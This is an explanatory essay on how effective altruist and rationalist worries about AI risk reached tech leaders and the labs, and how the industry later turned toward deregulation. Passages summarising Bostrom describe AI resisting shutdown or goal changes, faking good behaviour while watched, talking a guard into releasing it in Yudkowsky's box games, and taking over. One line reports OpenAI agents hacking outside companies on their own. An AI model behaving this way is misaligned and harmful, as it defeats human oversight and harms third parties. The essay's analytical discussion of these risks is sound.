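# How the AI industry moved from effective altruist concern about AI risk to competition and deregulation

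## What did effective altruism say about AI, and what does a deregulatory industry want?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, begun around 2009, whose members use evidence and reasoning to find how time and money can do the most good. During the 2010s, many of them came to see advanced artificial intelligence as one of the gravest dangers to humanity. Their ideas and money reached people who founded or ran frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. By 2025, much of the industry was asking the US government for fewer rules. Supporters of deregulation believe government should place few or no binding duties on AI developers and should remove existing ones.

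Both outlooks now figure in national politics. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that senior Trump administration officials made EA a target in September 2026. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Democrats won both houses of Congress that November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

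### From a drowning child to advanced AI

EA's central moral idea comes from the Australian philosopher Peter Singer's essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). He wrote it in November 1971, when nine million refugees from East Bengal lacked food, shelter and medical care. He argues that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, someone who passes a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even if their clothes get muddy.

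Singer drew two conclusions that most people resist. The first is that distance makes no moral difference, so a refugee ten thousand miles away has the same claim on us as a neighbour's child. The second is that each person's duty is no smaller because millions of others could also help. On this view, giving to famine relief is an obligation, and it is wrong to buy new clothes just to look well dressed when the money could relieve a famine.

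People who accept an obligation to give must still decide where their money will prevent the most harm. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which analyses how much good particular charities do. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 per cent of their income. An AFP explainer in The Standard tells this history and quotes the philosopher Richard Chappell, an EA proponent, on the movement's three big causes: global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk. AI belongs to the last, which Chappell calls the most controversial.

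In Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, rejects the common assumption among outsiders that EA and worry about AI are the same thing. He concedes that AI now gets the most emphasis, but says global health and development has received much more money for many years.

AI moved up the list because of longtermism, the view that protecting people who will live in the far future is a leading moral priority. Singer had argued that distance in space does not weaken a moral claim, and longtermists say much the same of distance in time. Their main concern is existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's prospects. The standard definition comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the dangers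 of AI to a wide readership.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, describe two ways AI could ruin the far future. In the first, a takeover, a system as capable as a person redesigns itself until it far exceeds human abilities. It then gathers resources and removes threats to its survival, including people, because both help with almost any goal. In the second, which they call entrenchment, an authoritarian state builds such a system first, uses it to dominate the world, and hands control to an AI successor with the ruler's goals. Either outcome could last as long as civilisation does. Greaves and MacAskill therefore want more technical research on making AI systems do what people intend, and policy work on cooperation between companies and countries. Both are parts of AI safety, which here means work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of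 human control over it.

### The expected-value argument

The case for putting such work ahead of malaria nets is a calculation. The expected value of an action is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. The argument then goes:

1. People who will live later matter as much as people alive now.
2. If humanity survives, there may be vastly more of them than there are of us.
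3. An existential catastrophe would deprive them of life, or of a life worth having, and nobody could undo it.
4. Money spent today can make such a catastrophe slightly less likely.
5. Multiply the reduction in probability by the number of lives at stake. If the result exceeds what the same money would achieve elsewhere, reducing the risk comes first.

In an example with invented numbers, a donor has $1 million, and malaria nets save one life for every $5,000, so the donor can save 200 people by buying nets. The same sum spent on AI safety research would lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion, so it would almost certainly save nobody. But if ten trillion people would live in the future barring extinction, the research saves 10,000 lives in expectation, fifty times as many as the nets. If the future holds only 100 billion people, the research saves 100 lives in expectation, half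 as many as the nets.

Greaves and MacAskill assume that the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe this century is at least 0.1 per cent, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent it in 1 per cent of the cases where it would otherwise happen. On their main estimate of the future population, 10²⁴ people, each $100 then does as much good as saving a trillion lives. On their most cautious estimate, 10¹⁴ people, it does as much good as saving 100. By comparison, $100 spent on malaria nets saves 0.025 lives. They admit that no hard quantitative evidence guides cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety, so their figure for what $1 billion would achieve is a judgement.

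If the catastrophe would kill everyone, and only the eight billion or so people now alive are counted, then on the same cautious assumptions $100 spent on reducing the risk saves about 0.008 lives, roughly a third of what it saves when spent on nets. But Greaves and MacAskill also cite a survey of 352 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 per cent. If that figure replaces 0.1 per cent, $100 saves 0.4 lives, sixteen times the figure for nets. Someone who thinks the danger is that high, and that money can reduce it, has reason to worry about AI without accepting longtermism.

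Critics have disputed nearly every premise. Some deny that creating additional happy people makes the world better, which removes most of the lives from the calculation. Others discount the welfare of future people, or put present duties such as reparations first. The most important premise is probably the last, that a tiny probability of an enormous benefit should count at its full expected value. Many people would refuse such a bet however large the prize, and Greaves and MacAskill accept that their argument may fail without this premise.

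David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts the moral premises but disputes the arithmetic. Because humanity faces risks in every century, preventing extinction in this one does not secure the trillions of lives that might follow. If the risk of extinction is a constant 20 per cent per century, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries. Removing this century's risk entirely raises that to five. The gain is one century of human life, which is a great deal but far from astronomical. Riley Harris, in *Summary: High risk, low reward*, explains that in the simple model the gain is at most one century, whatever the level of risk.

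Thorstad showed how large the correction can be by reworking a published estimate that spending against engineered pandemics would cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If total existential risk is 20 per cent a century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. If total risk is 1 per cent, the original estimate hardly changes. A higher estimate of total risk therefore weakens the case for treating any single risk as overwhelmingly important.

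Longtermists can answer that we live in a "time of perils", a short dangerous period after which risk falls and stays very low. If so, surviving it would secure a vast future. Thorstad examined three arguments that we live in such a period and found none convincing. He still counts existential risk among several worthwhile priorities, and his objection does little to weaken the simpler case for reducing it, which is to protect people alive today.

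### Two neighbouring communities

The rationalist community, which is older than EA and shares some of its members and ideas, had these fears first. It grew up online around the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, traces the community's organised form to 2000, when Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His original aim was to speed up artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The institute began to focus on the dangers in 2005, after its staff concluded that such a system might exterminate humanity.

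The two groups differed in temperament and strategy. Yudkowsky's circle thought that aligning AGI with human values was extremely hard and that AI progress would eventually accelerate sharply. The people linked to EA who gained influence from about 2015, including Karnofsky and the researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, expected gradual progress and more tractable problems, so working closely with the industry made sense to them. Campos and Schiff consider this disagreement a main source of later quarrels over strategy.

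Research on AI's present harms comes from a separate field, AI ethics, whose scholars study discrimination by automated systems, surveillance, opacity and the concentration of power. The field gained momentum when deployed systems began to injure identifiable people. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) describes how some of these scholars criticised AI safety for its ties to EA, longtermism and rationalism, which they believed had made the field homogeneous and shut out other voices. The two camps share some aims, such as independent audits. But "support for AI regulation" covers both present harms and extinction risk, and a company can oppose a law against biased hiring software and still fear extinction, or the reverse.

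### The case for few rules

Advocates of deregulation start from AI's benefits. They argue that if AI can help cure diseases, more people will die if it is delayed, though nobody can name them in advance. The Townhall column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) calls on the president to direct federal AI research toward curing cancer before his term ends, and favors a quick agreement with the labs over years of agency rulemaking.

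The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws with one set of national rules, known as federal preemption, would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that would come from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions.

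Advocates say the harms to be weighed against these benefits are mostly speculative. In their view, extinction is a forecast, and legislators will probably write bad rules for machines that do not yet exist. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, calls the groups behind the warnings a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The argument that the harms are speculative became harder to make in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies on its own. Even the Townhall columnist, who opposes a slowdown, wants the labs to stop racing to build systems that design their own successors.

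Regulation can also affect competition at home. A giant company can easily afford a compliance department that might bankrupt a start-up, so rules meant to restrain the largest labs can end up protecting them. Economists call it regulatory capture when regulated companies shape the rules to serve themselves. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, by CCIA's count. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, told a panel that such laws can conflict, since some require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they need to do it. He expects smaller businesses to bear the heaviest costs. He may be right, but his association's members include some of the largest technology companies.

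The last argument is that if American rules slow down American labs while Chinese labs carry on, the United States will lose its lead and the world will be no safer. According to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026), the Trump administration also fears that a slowdown would hurt the stock market, which AI shares have lifted.

The most sweeping versions of this position come from effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement for the fastest possible technological progress, and the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). Other supporters of deregulation ask for less than their opponents suggest. The White House asked in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which still implies some standard. Schruers agreed with his fellow panellists that AI needs more oversight, and said that preemption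 was not a goal in itself. Proposals from the EA side are also less extreme than their opponents suggest. *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of EA, favours secure storage of AI models, tighter controls on chip exports to China and protection for whistleblowers.

Both camps weigh benefits against drawbacks, and they disagree most about which mistakes can be corrected. If a harmful product can be fixed or withdrawn, it makes sense to wait for evidence of harm, and early rules are mostly a burden. But that evidence would come too late if the first serious failure could be irreversible. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, made a more modest version of the second argument on the same panel, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" when he objected to a three-year ban on new state rules.

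### How to measure a shift

Anyone who says the industry moved from one outlook to the other has to specify what changed. Public statements, such as essays, testimony and open letters, are the easiest record to find. They are dated and attributed, but they are easy to make and speakers tailor them to their audience.

Policy positions are better evidence of what a company wants, because a company that backs or fights a particular bill accepts some consequences. But companies often act through trade groups. In May 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law (he signed it), and the request is only weak evidence of what any single member wanted.

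Conduct means what a lab spends on safety, who stays to work on it, and whether the lab holds back a model it considers dangerous. Conduct is harder to fake than other evidence, but it is also easier to misread. For example, safety spending can grow every year while shrinking as a share of the budget. Outside funding for safety is also relevant. Campos and Schiff report that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest EA-linked funder of AI safety, had made $330 million in grants in the field by 2023.

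The three can move separately, even in opposite directions. In 2023, the chief executives of the top AI companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, while technology companies greatly increased their investment in AI. Someone who looked only at what the companies said would have concluded that the industry was growing more cautious.

"Technology leaders" also never agreed about AI risk. In 2021, Greaves and MacAskill listed Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Bill Gates among those worried about it. When Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg answered that it was safer to spend most computing power on serving people. Comparing Musk's 2014 warnings with Zuckerberg's reply would show only that the two men differ. To find a change in views, it is better to follow the same person or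 company over time, and to check separately whether new, less worried people have joined the conversation. The EA label helps little here, because Amodei says he is not part of EA, although Karnofsky is his brother-in-law and a former roommate.

### Timeline

- **1972:** Singer publishes *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*.
- **2000:** Yudkowsky founds the Singularity Institute.
- **2007–2009:** GiveWell and Giving What We Can begin work.
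- **2015:** Musk gives $10 million for research on AI risk and helps to found OpenAI.
- **2021:** Amodei and other former OpenAI staff start Anthropic.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT; the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, run by the EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried, collapses.
- **2023:** Lab chiefs sign the statement on extinction risk.
- **2025:** The Senate votes 99 to 1 in July against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws; in December Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge such laws.
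- **September 2026:** Several lab leaders call for a slower pace, and administration officials attack EA.
- **November 2026:** Democrats win majorities in the House and Senate.

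## How did the fear of advanced AI reach technology leaders?

Fear of advanced AI reached technology leaders mostly through personal contact. Between 2000 and 2015, a few writers, donors and philosophers spread it at conferences and private parties, and from 2014 also through one widely read book. They began before effective altruism existed. The first famous donor among them, the investor Peter Thiel, both worried about AI and disliked regulation, so the two attitudes appeared together from early on.

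### Thiel and the Singularity Summits

Yudkowsky's co-founders at the Singularity Institute, Brian and Sabine Atkins, also funded it. The singularity is a hypothetical moment when machines become more intelligent than people, after which nobody can predict events. The institute's stated mission until 2006 was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. In 2005, the institute turned to the dangers of machines more intelligent than people and moved to Silicon Valley.

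Thiel had co-founded PayPal and was Facebook's first outside investor. In a correction to Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, the institute's director, Tyler Emerson, wrote that Yudkowsky's work was part of what drew Thiel in. Thiel and Emerson moderated the summit, a free one-day event in May 2006, and Thiel's hedge fund co-sponsored it. The speakers named in the press release that Yudkowsky (2006) circulated in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* included Bostrom, the head of Stanford's AI laboratory, a venture capitalist and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who looked forward to the singularity. A year later, Thiel backed a $400,000 matching fund for the institute's research, according to Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007).

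The second summit, in San Francisco in September 2007, lasted two days and cost $50 to attend. In *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, Bailey (2007) put the audience at about 600. Google's director of research, Peter Norvig, was on the programme, and Thiel gave a party at his house for perhaps 100 guests. In *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, Emerson (2007) said he had created the event because only a small group of scientists knew about the central issues.

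Thiel explained his reasons between sessions, in an interview for Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'*. He gave to causes that would benefit everyone but no market would pay for, often because the results were 20 to 40 years away. Companies could not wait that long, he said, and governments and universities found such work too unconventional. He would not put a probability on the singularity. He compared it to the prospect of a communist revolution in the early twentieth century, when nobody could have given odds but people would have been wise to worry.

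Thiel was paying for research on AI risk in 2007, but in an interview that year he argued against restraint. The interviewer asked about Bill Joy, a computer scientist who wanted humanity to give up AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology as too dangerous. Thiel replied that if virtuous people gave them up, evil people would develop them, perhaps in the Chinese military, and that only a totalitarian world state could enforce a ban. He feared that bureaucratic regulation was holding back researchers in free countries, and wanted to "hit the accelerator really hard". He was already making the argument, now central to the case for deregulation, that restraint at home hands the lead to China.

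Thiel said on a panel with Yudkowsky at the 2009 summit that joining the effort to "save the world" had come naturally, according to The New Atlantis. He also asked other rich people to give. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* describes an evening when he presented eight unusual organisations, including the institute, to about 200 guests and offered to match their donations up to $1,000 per guest for each group. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met Thiel through the 2010 summit, shortly before they founded the AI company DeepMind, and he became an early investor.

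The institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, received modest sums. MIRI's *Top Contributors* puts the Thiel Foundation's total at $1,627,000, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, has given almost exactly as much. Thiel's introductions probably mattered more than his money, though their effect is harder to measure.

Effective altruists were slower to commit. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. But he did not consider the institute a good use of a donor's money. He compared such donations to "Pascal's mugging", in which someone tells a story too vague for its probability to be estimated, but promises a payoff so large that handing over the money seems mathematically justified. He was also bothered that the arguments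 for focusing on existential risk would sound equally good regardless of the facts about the world or the people doing the work. He preferred projects whose results donors could check within a few years. He still held his original view in January 2012.

### What *Superintelligence* argued

Bostrom had directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford since 2005, and his book gave these worries an academic form. *What is superintelligence?*, an article in The Independent, quotes his definition of superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". His book opens with a fable about sparrows who decide that an owl would make a useful servant and go looking for an egg. One sparrow suggests learning how to tame an owl first, but most of the flock thinks finding an egg is hard enough. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished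 because he thinks humanity is still trying to build a superintelligence.

The book's first main claim is the orthogonality thesis, that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding effective ways to reach a goal, whatever the goal is. His best-known example, from a 2003 paper, is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Greater intelligence would make it better at producing paperclips but would give it no reason to pursue anything else. If the thesis is right, we cannot rely on a very intelligent machine to work out for itself that it should treat people well.

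The second claim, instrumental convergence, is that machines with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2008. A machine cannot make paperclips or cure diseases once it is switched off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to prevent people from switching it off. It has a similar reason to stop people from changing its goal, since it would then no longer work towards the original one. More energy, materials and computing power would also help with almost any task. A machine could therefore protect itself and acquire resources at people's expense, even if its programmer never instructed it to do either.

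Together these claims produce what Bostrom calls the control problem, which is how people can keep control of something much more capable than they are. One approach is to limit what the machine can do, for example by running it on a computer with no network connection. But someone has to read its answers, and it might persuade that person to release it. Yudkowsky had tested this in text-only games where he played the confined AI and another person played its guard. The *Timeline* records three games between 2002 and 2005, and the guard let him out each time. This is weak evidence, because he kept the conversations secret and lost two later games.

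The other approach is to give the machine goals that are safe to pursue. This is difficult because instructions can leave out most of what we mean. A machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. Tests might not reveal the problem, because a machine with bad goals would have reason to behave well while it was weak and people were watching. Bostrom calls its later change of behaviour the treacherous turn.

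The danger then depends largely on how fast AI improves. Bostrom thought that a machine able to improve its own design might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or months, which would leave no time to learn from mistakes. If progress takes decades, engineers can find faults in weaker systems and fix them before building stronger ones. A reader who expects slow progress can therefore accept both of his main claims and still think the danger is manageable.

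Sam Altman's *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015) shows why the argument appealed to engineers. Altman, then president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains start-ups, called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the topic. He explained that most AI development uses a "fitness function", a measure that the program tries to maximise, and that as a student in Stanford's AI lab he had learned that programs often do so in unexpected ways. Anyone who had written such programs would have seen small versions of the paperclip problem. In Bostrom's account, the catastrophe starts with a bug, and the machine doesn't need to be conscious or malicious to cause it. Altman compared this to the way we wash our hands without any ill will towards the bacteria.

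Altman also admitted that he did not know when machines would surpass people, and thought it might take ten years or a hundred. He said that researchers had made little progress in 40 years on the hardest parts, such as learning and creativity. But he thought human intelligence might turn out to be a few simple algorithms running on a lot of computing power, in which case progress could look slow and then suddenly accelerate.

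### Musk, Hawking and Gates

Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in August 2014, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He already knew the field as an investor in DeepMind, and he argued with Google co-founder Larry Page about the danger. That October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that AI developers were "summoning the demon", and that he was increasingly inclined to favour national or international oversight.

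The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC in December that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. In January 2015, Bill Gates said in a Reddit question-and-answer session that he expected machines to be helpful at first and a concern some decades later, and that he did not understand why some people were not worried. Supporters soon collected such remarks. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, for example, quotes all three men alongside Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who warned of "species-ending problems".

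These endorsements made the subject respectable, but they added little evidence that the danger was real. Musk, Hawking and Gates did not do AI research. AI researchers had more reason to listen to Russell, who worked in the field and had written its standard textbook with Norvig.

### The Puerto Rico conference

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, connected the institute's circle with mainstream science. MIRI's *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) lists his arrival on its advisory board among the year's achievements. In 2014 he, Tallinn and three others founded the Future of Life Institute. Its first large conference, which Tallinn helped pay for, took place in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015.

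The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists all three founders of DeepMind, which Google had bought a year earlier, on the conference's scientific organising committee, along with Russell, Norvig and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The organisers kept the meeting secret until it was over, barred journalists, and forbade participants to share anyone's remarks without permission. The group photograph shows nearly 80 people, including Musk, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Google's general counsel Kent Walker, and Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher who helped to found OpenAI later that year.

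Biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* show that the older networks overlapped with the new one. The guests included Luke Nosek, who co-founded PayPal and later the venture firm Founders Fund, and three people from MIRI besides Yudkowsky. Guests from the EA side included Toby Ord, Paul Christiano, and Howie Lempel, who was studying global catastrophic risks for GiveWell's Open Philanthropy Project.

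Participants discussed more than extinction. They spent one session on jobs and economic growth and another on law, including who should be liable when a self-driving car crashes. The session closest to Bostrom's concerns was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Musk spoke with Bostrom, Tallinn and the computer scientist Bart Selman, and then a panel that included Yudkowsky and Legg took place. A year or two earlier, few senior AI researchers would have joined Yudkowsky to discuss whether "friendly AI" was possible. A member of the rationalist forum LessWrong wrote in *Slides online from The Future of AI* that they were delighted to see so many famous names beside ones familiar from the forum, and that they expected another extraordinary year for "AI risk concerns going mainstream".

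Participants also circulated a letter titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence: an Open Letter* (Future of Humanity Institute, 2015). Its signatories called for more research on making AI systems reliable, useful and able to do what people want. They did not mention extinction or ask for any law. An attached paper listed research topics ranging from unemployment and autonomous weapons to the control of very capable machines. The mild wording helped attract thousands of signatures, including that of Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI research, who thought fears of a machine takeover were misplaced. A signature therefore shows support for safety research but is weak evidence of what the signer believed about human survival.

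Musk announced a $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute within days of the letter's release. That was about six times what the Thiel Foundation has given MIRI in total. In July 2015 the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams, using Musk's money and a smaller contribution from Open Philanthropy. Several teams studied how a machine could learn what people want by watching what they do. Others worked on getting AI systems to explain their decisions, on the economic effects of automation, and on keeping weapons under human control. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for AI policy led by Bostrom. MIRI also received a grant.

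Most of the money went to university researchers, who could now work on AI safety without joining an institute that many of their colleagues considered eccentric.

### Altman asks for regulation

In early March 2015 Altman went further than the letter's signatories. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he wrote that the United States and all other governments should regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence. He believed that technology was generally over-regulated, but made an exception where the survival of humanity was at stake. Because the government had lost the trust of technology companies, he thought the job would need a new agency. He proposed that regulators should:

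- watch for groups anywhere that are building such systems, and have companies periodically show their current capabilities;
- require safeguards beyond a certain point, such as computers with no network connection, human approval for each round of self-improvement, and outside reviews of code;
- require the first superhuman system to do no harm to humanity, detect any rivals and otherwise have no effect on the world;
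- provide generous funding to groups that comply, especially those doing safety research;
- develop a longer-term plan for living with such machines, perhaps by merging with them.

Altman expected the rules to work largely through finance, since most venture capital firms and large companies do not want to break major laws. He also wanted the rules to slow innovation as little as possible. He answered the objection that regulation would drive development abroad by arguing that a little regulation was unlikely to overcome America's huge lead in talent. Thiel had considered the same problem in 2007 and reached the opposite conclusion.

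Altman admitted that the proposal had large gaps. Nobody knew how to build the required obedience into a machine, and he doubted that the safeguards would prevent anything except accidents. But he was asking for binding duties on an industry he was about to enter, so the post is a useful baseline for his later positions. The acknowledgements also show how closely connected these groups had become. Altman thanked Dario Amodei "especially" for reading drafts, along with Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director.

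When Dataconomy published *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* in 2015, AI regulation had a few famous supporters, and no government was preparing the kind of rules Altman described, but the article made regulation sound like a popular cause.

### The doubters

Most AI researchers did not share the alarm. Altman wrote that people in the field generally thought superhuman machines were many years away. The best-known reply came in 2015 from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, where Amodei also worked. Ng said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He saw no way to get from the software of the day to machines with wills of their own, and thought that talk of killer robots distracted people from the job losses that automation might soon cause.

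Despite their difference in tone, Altman and Ng both thought advanced AI was probably far off. They disagreed about whether anyone could usefully prepare for it. Starting early makes sense if safety research takes decades and depends little on how the eventual systems work, but much of the early work will be wasted if the research depends on details that nobody yet knows.

Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist, argued in November 2014 that the worriers were mistaking recent large improvements at particular tasks, such as recognising images, for a sign that machines with intentions were close. He was already familiar with the institute's case, having heard it in person years earlier, when he was on the programme of the 2007 summit.

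Others found the movement odd. Scientific American called the singularity "a peculiar movement", and The Independent's report from the 2010 summit, *Revenge of the nerds*, asked whether its visionaries were leading everyone towards a "nerdocalypse". The movement was also small. The Singularity Institute had about four resident researchers at the end of 2010, and that year's summit drew about 600 people, roughly as many as in 2007. Even in Puerto Rico, many of the guests were economists, lawyers or computer scientists with other interests.

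Several of the most powerful people in technology were not convinced that advanced AI was dangerous. In 2017 Mark Zuckerberg called predictions of doom "pretty irresponsible", and Musk answered that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. When Zuckerberg opposed a slowdown in 2026, his position was consistent with his 2017 statement. Altman and Musk, by contrast, had each asked for government oversight before they founded OpenAI.

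## What part did effective altruists play in founding the AI labs?

Effective altruists had almost no part in founding DeepMind in 2010. They advised, staffed and funded OpenAI, but other people started it in 2015 and provided most of its money. They played a much larger part in Anthropic, where much of the early capital and many of the first employees came from the movement or groups close to it. People in a movement can influence a company through its founders' ideas, its funding, its board and its staff. At these three labs, those kinds of influence often came from different people at different times.

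### DeepMind and the rationalists

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London to build AGI. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines and spent months reading Yudkowsky's arguments and commenting on LessWrong. In a 2011 interview for that forum, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease a close second.

DeepMind's first funding came through the same circle. Campos and Schiff record that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to Thiel. Hassabis knew that Thiel was a strong chess player, so he opened by talking about chess and saved his pitch for later. Thiel's venture fund put in about £1.4 million of the first £2 million. Few investors at the time would consider a company that had no product and aimed to build AGI, and Hassabis has said he needed someone crazy enough to back it. Tallinn also invested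 in the company and advised it, partly so that someone who worried about AI would have a say in its work.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. Musk did not want Larry Page to control the technology, and he and Luke Nosek had tried to raise the money to buy the company themselves. DeepMind's founders were concerned about the technology's dangers and attached two conditions to the sale: Google could not use it for military purposes, and an ethics board would oversee the development of AGI. The founders had little power to enforce these conditions after the sale. Google never published the board's membership, and the board reportedly met only once, in 2015, at the headquarters of Musk's company SpaceX.

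It is hard to credit EA with any of this. A group in Oxford chose the name "effective altruism" in 2011, a year after DeepMind was founded. In 2010 the members of Giving What We Can were still concerned with global poverty. Legg's worries came from the rationalists and from futurists such as Kurzweil.

Some effective altruists have argued online that the movement should accept a share of the responsibility anyway. They point out that its members take credit for GiveWell, which dates from 2007, so they cannot disown Yudkowsky merely because he also came before the movement. They are right to ask for consistency, but GiveWell's founders went on to help build EA and DeepMind's founders did not.

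The movement's influence there came later, through staff. Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, joined DeepMind as a safety researcher in 2016. Forlini describes effective altruists who sought jobs at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic because they believed AI could greatly help humanity but could also destroy it. Engineers were receptive to the movement. In The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, the philosopher Theodore Lechterman suggests that a data-driven movement is easier to sell to people who already use data to make decisions.

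### Musk, Page and the launch of OpenAI

Musk says OpenAI exists because Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist". He testified about this in April 2026, in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding purpose as a charity. Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* reports that Musk asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page replied that this would be fine as long as artificial intelligence survived. Page used the word when Musk called that insane. Peter Singer made the term famous, and it normally describes prejudice against animals. Musk decided that the opposite of Google would be a non-profit that shared its software with everyone.

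Musk had reasons to tell the story this way. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reported that Musk was seeking more than $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft, and that OpenAI's lawyer attributed the lawsuit to "sour grapes" over a lost power struggle. But there is good evidence that the quarrel happened. Max Tegmark watched the two men argue at a party and described the argument, including the insult, in a 2017 book, seven years before Musk sued.

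Altman had his own reasons. He had called for regulation in March 2015, and that May he suggested to Musk that someone other than Google should build AGI first. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported evidence from the trial that the two men became close that year over a shared wish to develop AI more safely than companies driven by profit would.

Effective altruists had contact with OpenAI's founders but did not lead the project. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano attended the dinner where the founders discussed the plan, according to Campos and Schiff, but neither was a founder. Musk recruited Ilya Sutskever from Google to lead the research, and Musk says Page never spoke to him again.

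OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015. It said that being a non-profit would let it work for humanity as a whole without needing to make money. It promised that it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Musk, Altman, Thiel, Amazon's cloud business and others had committed $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in its first few years.

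OpenAI's non-profit received much less than $1 billion. Roytburg puts Musk's donations at $38 million or more. OpenAI said in 2024 that the non-profit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

OpenAI's promise of openness worried some people who shared its founders' fears. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog was popular with rationalists and effective altruists, asked within days of the launch whether AI should be open at all. If advanced AI is dangerous, publishing the method also gives it to careless and malicious people. Open Philanthropy had similar doubts, but within sixteen months it was one of OpenAI's largest donors.

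### The $30 million grant

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy replied with a larger proposal, set out in *OpenAI general support* (2017). Open Philanthropy would give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, to use for any purpose. Its executive director, Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other director. OpenAI spent roughly $30 million in 2017, so a year's $10 million would have covered about a third of that year's costs.

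Open Philanthropy said publicly that the main purpose of its grant to OpenAI was influence. It thought general support for OpenAI was probably useful in itself, but the case for the grant depended on the partnership. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, careful study of future policy problems, and good basic research.

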